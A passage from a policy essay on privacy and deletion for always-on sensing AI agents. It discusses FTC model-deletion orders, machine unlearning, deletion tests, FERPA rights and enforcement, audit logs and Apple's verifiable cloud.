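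Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, made this argument in a statement on Everalbum, saying the company must "forfeit the fruits of its deception". He objected that earlier settlements with Google and Facebook had let those companies keep technology they had improved with unlawfully obtained data. The FTC could not seek a penalty from Everalbum for a first offense, so deletion was the settlement's most burdensome requirement.

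Deleting the model is a suitable remedy for a face recognition model built largely from one app's photos, but it is much harder to justify for a general model trained on thousands of sources. The Everalbum and Kurbo orders covered models developed "in whole or in part" with the data and set no minimum share. If a vendor trained a model on a trillion words and one word in a million came from unlawfully kept transcripts, an order with the same wording would require it to destroy the whole model. Millions of users might lose a service, including deaf people who rely on its captions, and the vendor could lose far more than it gained from the transcripts. A regulator might hesitate to demand this, so the threat of deletion would be weakest against the companies with the most data.

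The Washington Legal Foundation (2021), which often opposes regulation, also asked whether the order against Everalbum destroyed the company's intellectual property rights or only one use of them, and whether the company could build the same technology again. If a company can retrain the same design on lawful data, it loses the original training run and some time. That seems fair, since its competitors had to pay for lawful data from the start.

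For a large model, a more proportionate order would require the vendor to return to a version that predates the use of the unlawful data and retrain from there. If the vendor used the data only to adapt an existing model, it could delete the adapted version and keep the original. Both approaches depend on records of which data went into which training run. A vendor without such records should have to treat as affected every model that might have been trained on the data. Otherwise, it would benefit from poor record-keeping.

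### Seven places where a conversation can survive

Alexa mostly stored single requests, but a sensing agent combines conversations into longer-term memory, so there are more places to look for data to delete. The table shows the path of the colleague's remark through a typical system.

| Layer | How the remark could survive | What full deletion would take |
|---|---|---|
| Raw files | The phone deletes the audio, but a copy remains on a server | Deleting every copy |
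| Transcripts | The audio disappears and the text stays, as with Alexa | Linking each transcript to its recording |
| Summaries | A monthly summary still mentions "cover for March" | Rewriting or deleting every summary that used it |
| Habit profiles | The agent still lists her as often unavailable | Recalculating the profile without it |
| Search indexes | A numerical entry for the conversation can still match a search | Removing the entry and clearing saved results |
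| Backups | An old copy returns when the vendor repairs a fault | Repeating the deletion after every restoration |
| Model weights | A model can still reproduce or use what she said | Retraining, or a reliable way to unlearn it |

Removing one conversation from a summary is difficult because the summary may cover 20 of them. The software could rewrite the summary from the other 19, but the agent may already have deleted those recordings and transcripts. Keeping the raw material for longer would solve this problem but create too much privacy risk. A better solution is to label each sentence of a summary with the conversation it came from, so the software can remove only the sentences from that conversation. If a sentence combines several conversations, the software should delete the whole sentence.

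A habit profile may show no trace of the conversations behind it. If the software inferred the trait "often unavailable" from conversations about an operation, a search for "operation" would not find that trait. The software therefore needs a record of which conversations contributed to each trait. That record is itself sensitive and should be deleted along with the last item it describes.

A vendor can make deleted conversations unreadable in old backups by encrypting each conversation with a separate key, keeping the keys outside the ordinary backups, and destroying the right key when someone deletes a conversation. After the Alexa case, the FTC advised companies to delete relevant files from backups and separate databases as well as the main database.

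Some effects cannot be undone from inside the system. If the agent has already emailed a manager about the colleague's absence, the manager has a copy. The vendor could at least tell the user which messages relied on the deleted conversation, so the user can contact the recipients.

### What research on always-on agents leaves untested

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents whose behavior depends on information stored from earlier sessions. It records which stages of memory each work addresses, from first observing something to undoing its effects.

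| Stage | Works that address it | Share of the 435 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving stored information | 269 | 62% |
| Updating it | 127 | 29% |
| Auditing how the agent used it | 88 | 20% |
| Forgetting it | 66 | 15% |
| Reversing its effects | 27 | 6% |

The survey covers selected research, not all of it, and a work can count toward several stages. A work can also address forgetting without testing it, so the count of 66 probably overstates how much research there is on whether deletion succeeds. The 27 also include quite different things, such as restoring an earlier version of a memory and undoing a payment.

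Ding and colleagues describe most forgetting in these systems as changing how memories are retrieved rather than erasing them. One common method gradually lowers the priority of memories that the agent rarely uses. This can keep old details from cluttering its answers, but the right question can still bring them back. Another method lets users see stored memories and delete them by hand. This is closer to what people expect, but it removes only the memory shown on the screen and leaves the summaries and index entries made from it.

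The survey proposes a stricter standard called deletion propagation, under which deletion of a record must extend to its summaries, numerical representations, saved prompts and anything else derived from it. Standard memory tests do not measure this. They usually check whether an agent can find the right fact, so an agent that kept everything its user had deleted could still get an excellent score. The survey also runs a small pilot of a test that scores how agents change and recover stored information, and finds that current memory software does not expose some of the details needed to judge this.

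### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as though it had never been trained on certain data. The most dependable method is to remove the data and retrain the model from scratch, but for a large model this is far too expensive to do every time someone deletes a conversation.

An exact method that needs less computation divides the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. With 20 parts, a single deletion requires retraining only one of the 20 models. This advantage shrinks as requests accumulate: if 10 deletions fall at random across the parts, the vendor must retrain about 40% of the system on average, and with 50 deletions about 92%. Each model also learns from much less data, which is a serious drawback for language models that improve with scale.

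Approximate methods adjust the weights of the existing model. A developer might train it to stop giving a particular answer while continuing to train it on other material to preserve its general ability. This is much faster, but for large language models it generally isn't guaranteed to work. The model may avoid one wording of the answer but still give it in response to a different question, and later training may bring the answer back.

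A fair test of deletion compares the altered model with one that never saw the data. Testers should ask for the deleted fact directly, in other words and in other languages, and check whether the model predicts the original text suspiciously well. They should also measure what else the model lost, because removing a child's address is of little use if it ruins the model's ability to understand children.

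Ding and colleagues treat machine unlearning as a neighboring field that research on always-on agents should draw on. It would be simpler for vendors of these agents to keep private conversations out of shared models. An agent can still personalize its answers by looking things up in a separate memory, and deleting a memory entry is much easier than changing billions of weights. A vendor that wants to train a model on a user's speech could store the resulting changes in a small add-on file for that user and delete the file on request.

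### Planting a fact and looking for it afterward

The advocates' walnut experiment can be developed into a more systematic test, in which people who have agreed to take part stage conversations containing invented facts that a model would be very unlikely to guess. For example, an actor might say that a fictional cousin, Odile Farrant, keeps her canoe in locker 7316. If the four digits were chosen at random, a model that knew nothing about them would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing the number.

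1. The tester plants several facts, phrases each in different ways and lets the agent run for a month so that it forms summaries and profiles.
2. Before deleting anything, the tester checks which layers contain each fact. A search index that never stored the locker number cannot show whether deletion works.
3. The tester deletes half the conversations with the ordinary user controls and leaves the rest as a comparison.
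4. The tester asks direct and indirect questions, searches by meaning and sets tasks in which the fact would be useful, such as planning a canoe trip with Odile.
5. Someone with access to the vendor's systems searches the files, logs, indexes and a restored backup.
6. The tester repeats the probes after a day, a month and the next software update.

The undeleted facts matter because a broken agent would also fail to mention the canoe. Repeating the test would catch faults that return after a company thinks it has fixed them, as happened with Amazon's location data.

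Model weights need a separate version of the test. A model may not memorize a sentence it sees once, so failing to find that sentence later would be weak evidence that it had been deleted. The vendor could train a test model on data that includes some invented facts once, others 10 times and others 100 times, confirm that the model had learned some of them, and then apply its unlearning method. The resulting model should match one trained without those facts.

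Passing would be good evidence that the delete button works for this kind of conversation in the layers the tester examined, but it would not prove that deletion never fails. If a tester deletes 100 facts and finds none of them afterward, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. With 300 facts the limit falls to about 1%, which would still mean 10,000 failures a year for a vendor that handles a million deletions annually.

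The test also cannot find copies in places nobody thinks to search, such as a contractor's computer. An invented canoe is easier to trace than a real person's illness, which might survive as a vague trait with no distinctive words. Testers could also plant less obvious facts, such as a series of remarks suggesting that Odile is unwell, then delete every remark and check whether the agent still treats her as ill. A failure in any of these tests is more conclusive than a pass, because a deleted fact that comes back proves that a copy survived.

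## Rights to inspect and audit, and how they are enforced

A promise to delete a recording is hard to trust if nobody can check it. Parents who used Amazon's delete button in 2018 could not find the transcripts it left behind. Four different powers, all often called audits, might have exposed the problem.

| Power | Who uses it | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection and correction | The person recorded, or a parent | Errors in one person's data | The company must be able to find that person's data |
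| Customer audit | A school district or other buyer | Whether a vendor follows its contract | Buyers often lack staff and leverage |
| Ordered assessment | An assessor hired under a regulator's order | Whether promised safeguards exist and work | It usually starts after the harm |
| Technical verification | Any outside expert | Which software a system runs | The software may still do something people object to |

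### What FERPA lets parents see, correct and trace

Schools must let parents see their child's education records within a reasonable time and no more than 45 days after a request, according to the U.S. Department of Education's *How long does an educational agency or institution have to comply*. Some states set a shorter limit. Governors State University's *Additional FERPA Information* explains that schools generally have to provide copies only if a parent could not otherwise get access, such as when they live too far away. A school may not destroy a record while someone is waiting to see it. If a record covers several students, each parent may see only the information about their own child.

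Parents can also ask a school to correct a record that is inaccurate or misleading, or that violates the student's privacy. If the school refuses, the parents can have a hearing, and if they lose, they can add a statement that the school must keep with the disputed record. The procedure can fix a grade that a teacher entered wrongly, but not one that a parent considers harsh.

People need a right to correct a sensing agent's records because the agent interprets what it senses. *Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of an older adult who misses a dose of medication. The person may have forgotten, but may also be confused, have side effects or be refusing the drug. An agent that recorded "forgot" when the person had refused would be wrong about something important. The paper proposes agent memory that people can correct. A correction would also have to change anything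 the agent had inferred from the mistake, such as a note that the person's memory is failing.

FERPA also requires schools to log who requested or received a student's information and why, and parents can read the log. But schools do not have to log disclosures to school officials. Since most ed-tech vendors qualify as school officials, the log can omit much of the sharing that worries parents. If a sensing agent's log had a similar exemption for "service providers", it would leave out the cloud companies and contractors that users know least about.

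### New York's law and district contracts

New York's Education Law 2-d, passed in 2014, gives the state direct power over vendors. A contract that involves pupils' data must state what the vendor will use the data for, what will happen to it when the contract ends and how parents can challenge its accuracy. The state education department's chief privacy officer can investigate a vendor, inspect its facilities and records, and bar it from pupils' data for up to five years. Fines are limited to $1,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for repeated ones, with separate penalties for failing to report a breach, so a company that sells mainly to schools has much more to lose from a five-year ban.

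Elsewhere, a district's power to audit usually comes from its contract. The Student Data Privacy Consortium wrote standard agreements so that thousands of districts would not each have to negotiate their own. Vance and Sexton report that the effort began at Cambridge Public Schools and now includes districts in 35 states. The consortium's national agreement lets a district audit a vendor's privacy and security measures once a year, or after a breach. The district must give 10 business days' notice and sign a confidentiality agreement.

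Few districts have anyone who could examine a cloud company's systems, so many will never use their right to audit. In Los Angeles, the allegation that AllHere's chatbot used foreign servers came from a former engineer, not an audit. Districts could share audits as they have shared contracts, so that one competent examination serves them all. Privacy staff would also help. Utah's legislature paid for four full-time privacy professionals, who train staff in every district and give continuing technical help.

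Someone who buys a watch has no comparable audit clause, and a bystander has no contract. A hospital or large employer that buys sensing agents could demand audits, but the terms might protect only its own patients or workers. In the consumer market, a regulator or an independent body would have to audit in the district's place.

### Assessments under FTC orders

When the FTC settles a privacy or security case, it often requires the company to hire an independent assessor, who reports every two years for up to 20 years. Its 2023 order against Chegg, an ed-tech company that had suffered four data breaches, requires such assessments and also requires Chegg to let customers see and delete their data.

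These assessments check whether a company has the safeguards it agreed to and whether they work, but they can miss serious problems. Facebook was under a 2012 FTC order when the accounting firm PwC assessed its privacy controls for the two years to February 2017 and found them effective. Facebook had known since December 2015 that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data about its users. The FTC's $5 billion settlement with Facebook in 2019 gave the agency the power to approve the assessor and barred assessors from relying mainly on management's statements.

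Even an accurate assessment may not get a vendor to fix its problems. Illuminate's own security consultants had given it a C nearly two years before the breach, and the company left important problems unfixed. An assessment of a sensing agent's vendor should therefore set deadlines for repairs, and the vendor should have to publish the main findings.

### Why FERPA's main penalty went unused

The Education Department can withhold federal funding from a school that violates FERPA. In 2025 Elizabeth Laird of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, said that this penalty had been enforced "exactly zero times", according to Axios' *AI in education's potential privacy nightmare*. The size of the penalty helps explain why, since cutting a district's budget could harm the pupils whose privacy the law protects. The school also loses the money even if the vendor was at fault.

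The procedure also favors negotiation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* (2026), if the Education Department finds a violation based on a school's policy or practice, it must specify the steps the school must take and allow a reasonable time for them. It can withhold money or seek a cease and desist order only after that. The Justice Department can also sue. In 2002 a federal appeals court upheld an injunction that stopped Miami University in Ohio from releasing student records, so the law had some force even without the funding penalty.

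Parents and students cannot sue to enforce FERPA. In *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002), a university employee overheard a student say that Doe, who was training to be a teacher, had committed sexual misconduct. The employee looked into the allegation and reported it to the state agency that certifies teachers. Doe sued and won more than $1.1 million from a jury, including $450,000 for FERPA violations. The Supreme Court threw out the FERPA award, holding that Congress had not clearly given individuals a right they could enforce. The rest of the award was based on state law, including defamation.

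An overheard remark caused the harm in *Gonzaga*, and sensing agents will store many such remarks. A law that gives bystanders rights over these remarks should state that bystanders can sue, because courts are unlikely to infer a right to sue after that decision.

### The 2026 disputes over parents' access

The Education Department has recently enforced FERPA much more aggressively, mainly over whether schools must tell parents about a student's gender identity. In January 2026 it found that California's education department had violated the law through policies on "gender support plans", which schools kept apart from students' main files. The federal department maintains that a separate file is still an education record, which is consistent with Justice Scalia's view in *Owasso* that the law covers more than central files.

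On February 11, California told its schools that parents may see the plans. The same day, it sued to block what its Attorney General's Office describes as a threat to $4.9 billion in federal education funding (*Attorney General Bonta Sues Trump Administration to Block Unlawful Threat*, 2026). California argued that the Department had no evidence that anyone had refused a parent's request to see a plan (Education Week, 2026).

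In June the U.S. Department of Education referred a Kansas district to the Justice Department, which announced a lawsuit in September (*Justice Department Sues Kansas City, Kansas Public Schools*, 2026). In a Maryland case, parents said an assistant principal had refused to give them their child's records, according to the Education Department's *Trump Administration Cracks Down on School Districts Secretly “Transitioning” Students*. The administration has since made similar threats over mental health screening. *Trump administration threatens federal funds over mental health screenings* (Modan, 2026) reports that the two departments wrote to state attorneys general in October about "patterns of noncompliance". In November the Education Department opened investigations into five more districts.

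In its June and July announcements, the Department described the loss of funding only as a possibility. But a credible threat can change what schools do even if no funds are cut. California's letter may be an example, although the state presented it as a reminder of existing law. These cases also show how much enforcement depends on an agency's priorities when nobody else can bring a case. For decades the Department never cut off a school's funds, and it began threatening to do so widely once it had a cause it cared about.

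The disputes raise a problem for any right of access, because the person who holds the right may not be the person in the record. Gibbs notes in *School Districts in Five States Face Probes Into Hiding Gender Information* that schools generally adopted these policies to protect students who had not told their families. In a preliminary ruling in March 2026, the Supreme Court found that parents challenging California's policies would probably win on constitutional grounds. A parent who owns a family's sensing agent might similarly be able to read what a teenager told a friend. The law gives parents a strong claim to their own child's school records, but that doesn't mean the owner of a device should be able to inspect what everyone says in confidence.

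### The end of the Student Privacy Pledge

In 2014, the Future of Privacy Forum (a think tank) and a software trade group launched an industry pledge, the Student Privacy Pledge. Companies that signed it promised, among other things, not to sell pupils' data. As with ConnectEDU's privacy policy, breaking the promise could count as deceptive, so the FTC or a state attorney general could in principle enforce the pledge.

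Edmodo was among the first companies to sign the pledge. Illuminate signed too, and in 2022, after the breach, it became the first company the forum expelled. The forum retired the pledge in 2025. The pledge probably encouraged some companies to write better policies, but an organization can do little to prevent violations if it learns about them from the news. A pledge by the makers of sensing agents would have the same weakness unless somebody checked compliance before anything went wrong.

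### Which kind of enforcement changed behavior

The cases in the table come from different legal systems and involve very different conduct, so they are only a rough guide to deterrence.

| Enforcer | Case | Penalty or payment | Practical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | Edmodo | $6 million, suspended | Little, since its American service had closed |
| FTC and Justice Department | Amazon's Alexa | $25 million | New deletion duties |
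| Three state attorneys general | Illuminate | $5.1 million | A data inventory and a right to delete |
| Private plaintiffs | Lower Merion laptops | $610,000 | The district gave up the tracking program |
| Swedish regulator | Skellefteå attendance trial | About €20,000 | A court-approved limit on consent in schools |
| Danish regulator | Google's school products | Orders and a temporary ban | Google gave up the disputed uses |

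The size of a penalty is a poor predictor of how much a company changes its practices. The Danish regulator got the largest change in how a company used pupils' data by threatening to stop schools from using the product. None of the American penalties would worry a large company much. Suppose a vendor gains $10 million by keeping data unlawfully and has a one in ten chance of getting caught. The fine would have to exceed $100 million, four times what Amazon paid, for the vendor to expect a loss.

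European regulators can fine companies up to 4% of worldwide turnover under the GDPR, which would be a large enough penalty, but their school cases mostly targeted municipalities. State attorneys general can collect money for a first violation in cases where the FTC cannot, as with Illuminate. Enforcement was slow in both Europe and the United States. The states settled with Illuminate almost four years after the breach, and Google changed its terms about five years after the first complaint in Denmark.

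The private suit against Lower Merion took eight months, even though the evidence was unusually strong because the student had seen a photograph from his own laptop. About 70% of the settlement went to the lawyer, which left little for the people harmed. Private suits can have much larger effects when a statute sets damages in advance. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a suit under Illinois's biometric privacy law, which does not require proof of financial loss. In 2021 it shut down its face recognition system and deleted more than a billion face templates, although it cited broader concerns about the technology.

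The same kind of law can produce ruinous claims over technical mistakes, and lawyers may favor profitable cases over those involving more serious harm. For sensing agents, a sensible compromise would let regulators fine vendors for a first violation and let bystanders sue vendors for a fixed sum over serious violations, such as secretly keeping recordings or selling them. Ordinary wearers should face those suits only if they deliberately misuse the device. Bystanders can sue only if they find out about a violation, so private enforcement needs some form of audit to supply the evidence.

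### A bystander and an encrypted summary

Suppose the colleague who mentioned her operation at lunch asks Apple what a watch recorded about her. Apple cannot read Siri Recap's saved summaries because they sync with end-to-end encryption. The summaries also do not label speakers, so even if Apple could read them all, it might find only "discussed cover for a March absence" and be unable to tell whose absence it was.

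Encryption and the lack of speaker labels protect a bystander's privacy, but they also prevent Apple from answering her request for her data. Giving Apple the keys would expose everyone's summaries to its staff, hackers and the police, and identifying her by voice would require a voiceprint. The GDPR gives everyone, including bystanders, a right of access to their data, but it does not require a company to collect extra information just to identify whose data it holds.

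She could ask the wearer, who can read the summaries and delete them. That will usually work between friends, but not with a stranger or a hostile manager. An automatic method could use the kind of rotating codes that Apple and Google built into phones in 2020 to warn people about exposure to Covid:

1. While the agent is capturing speech, it broadcasts a random code that changes every few minutes.
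2. Phones nearby store the codes they receive for 30 days.
3. A bystander who objects sends a deletion request with the code from that conversation.
4. The vendor passes the request to the device that issued the code, and the device deletes what other people said during those minutes.

The vendor would not need to read the summary or learn the bystander's name. However, like a "do not record" signal, the system would depend on phones and on rival companies' cooperation. Someone could also receive a code without taking part in the conversation, since radio signals pass through walls. A landlord could use a request to erase the record of a promise to a tenant, so the wearer should get notice and a chance to block the deletion of evidence needed for a dispute.

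Bystanders should be able to request deletion this way but not to read the summary. If they could read it, a jealous husband who had been in the next room could see what his wife told a friend. FERPA limits access to a shared record to the part about the student concerned, but that rule would not work here because the software cannot separate one person's part from another's without speaker labels. Deletion reveals nothing to the person who requests it. Correction is harder to offer because people cannot correct what they cannot see, but a bystander could send a short statement for the wearer's device to attach to the summary.

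### When the audit log describes the user's day

An auditor checking whether an agent behaved properly needs a record of what it did. An agent that logged one event a minute for 16 hours a day would produce 960 entries a day, or about 350,000 a year. An entry such as "Tuesday 10:04, cancer clinic, two speakers, summary sent to daughter" reveals almost as much as the conversation itself. Chung and Badhe therefore treat audit logs as private data that needs limits on what it contains, who can access it and how long it is kept.

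The simplest remedy is to log access without content. The entry for the clinic could become "Tuesday: one summary made, one sent to a new recipient". This would let the user notice an unexpected message without the log mentioning the clinic or the daughter. But it may be too vague for an investigator who needs to know which message went where.

Chung and Badhe propose a record for organizations that manage many devices. It lists events such as data transfers, notices to users and deletion checks, but contains no messages, screenshots or inferred facts. A code replaces each recipient's name and changes between reporting periods, so analysts cannot easily follow one person's contacts for years. Reports leave out groups of devices so small that someone could identify their users. If a device sends no data, its results are marked as missing instead of being treated as a sign that nothing went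 wrong. The record would help an auditor notice that a software update had started sending data to a new company. Chung and Badhe collected no events from real devices, so nobody knows how well the record would catch problems.

Sealed logs could keep more detail for serious complaints. The device would encrypt each entry and compute a hash, a short fingerprint, from the entry and the previous entry's hash. Changing an old entry would change every later hash. Once a day the device would send its latest hash to an outside body, which could detect later tampering without reading the entries. To open the entries, an investigator would need one part of the key from the user and another from a regulator or court.

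A sealed log can prove that nobody altered an entry after it was sealed, but not that the entry was true or complete. A faulty device might never log a transfer. Sealing can also conflict with deletion, since removing an entry breaks the chain. The method for old backups works here too. The device encrypts each entry with its own key and destroys that key when the entry expires. The hash remains, so the chain stays intact, but nobody can read the entry.

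FERPA requires schools to keep the log of disclosures for as long as they keep the education record it belongs to. The same rule would make sense for a sensing agent's log entries about data leaving the device, because people may discover misuse long after the transfer. The agent could delete entries about routine capture after 30 days, along with the unsaved summaries they describe.

### Inspecting code and sampling behavior

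Outside experts can sometimes learn more from a vendor's code than from its logs, as they did with AllHere's chatbot. But inspectors need to know that the code they read is the code customers run, and a vendor may update it the following week. Inspectors can also learn little from code about how a language model will respond to a particular conversation, because that depends on the model's weights, which nobody can interpret just by reading them.

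Accredited auditors could test that behavior by buying a sample of ordinary devices, staging conversations with volunteers, and checking what the devices stored, sent and deleted. This would not expose any real user's data. The auditors should not tell the vendor which accounts are theirs, because the vendor could handle data from those accounts more carefully, much as Volkswagen programmed cars to pollute less during emissions tests.

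As with tests of deletion, an audit can find no failures even when rare ones exist. The table applies only if failures are independent and the auditor recognizes every one.

| True failure rate | Chance of seeing a failure in 100 tests | In 300 tests | In 3,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |

An auditor who ran a few hundred tests and could also examine Amazon's internal storage would probably have found the transcripts Amazon retained, because the fault was systematic. The same number of tests would probably miss a fault that affects one conversation in a thousand.

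Auditors also have to decide what to test before they see the results. If Chung and Badhe's hypothetical meeting assistant made no forbidden retrievals in 48 opportunities, they would still call the result inconclusive unless the testers had decided what to cover in advance and repeated the test after updates. Zhang and colleagues want smart glasses to be evaluated through long-term use and privacy audits as well as laboratory measurements, and they list auditable personal memory among the basic capabilities.

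Accreditation would not make auditors reliable by itself. The FTC approves private "safe harbor" programs that check companies' compliance with COPPA, and in 2021 it removed Aristotle International's program after raising concerns about how well it monitored its members. Auditors may also disagree. Chung and Badhe had two people rate four systems separately, and the two agreed on 19 of 20 ratings. This is weak evidence that independent auditors would agree, because both raters worked at Google and 12 of the ratings were in categories where all four systems came out the same.

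Payment is another problem, because a company that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one. Vendors could instead pay into a common fund, which a regulator would use to pay auditors it assigns and replaces every few years. This would cost more than letting a company's accountants write a report, and small vendors should pay less. A start-up that sells 5,000 devices could reasonably face a smaller audit than Apple, as long as the audit covered data deletion and transfers to other companies.

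### What Apple's verifiable cloud proves

Apple's Private Cloud Compute offers stronger evidence than a privacy policy. Apple says that independent security experts can verify "at any time" that it stores no data from requests and cannot read them. The verification works roughly as follows:

1. Apple publishes a cryptographic measurement of each version of the server software in a log that it cannot quietly change.
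2. A server proves to the user's device which version it is running.
3. The device sends its request only if that version appears in the log.
4. Researchers can inspect the published software and run it in a test environment.

If the hardware and cryptography work, Apple can't secretly send one user's requests to a different server program that saves them. A researcher who found code for keeping data could show it to everyone. This is an advantage over Amazon's assurances to parents about Alexa, which nobody outside the company could test.

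However, the evidence concerns only the server. It does not show whether the phone sent more data than the summary needed, whether the filter removed a credit card number, whether the summary was accurate, or whether the people in the conversation agreed. Chung and Badhe make a similar general point that proving which software is running does not prove that it uses data appropriately for the task.

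A tool for checking a system provides evidence of the system's behavior only when somebody uses it. Apple's test environment for Private Cloud Compute, for example, supports a claim about the design, but a researcher must run an experiment in it to produce evidence of behavior. A report after the fact can show where a request went and what it asked an outside service to do, but not that the user received a warning beforehand or how long the service kept the data. For exchanges with several turns, Private Cloud Compute can also keep an encrypted cache, which it cannot read between turns without keys from the user's device. An auditor should still include that cache in an inventory of stored data.

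Other vendors should adopt this kind of verification for any server that handles all-day recordings. Small companies would find it difficult to build, so they might have to rent verifiable servers from a larger one. Auditors would still need to test the watch and phone with staged conversations. In Cox's café test, the watch would have summarized what strangers said without their knowing it was listening, even if every server had run exactly the software Apple published.
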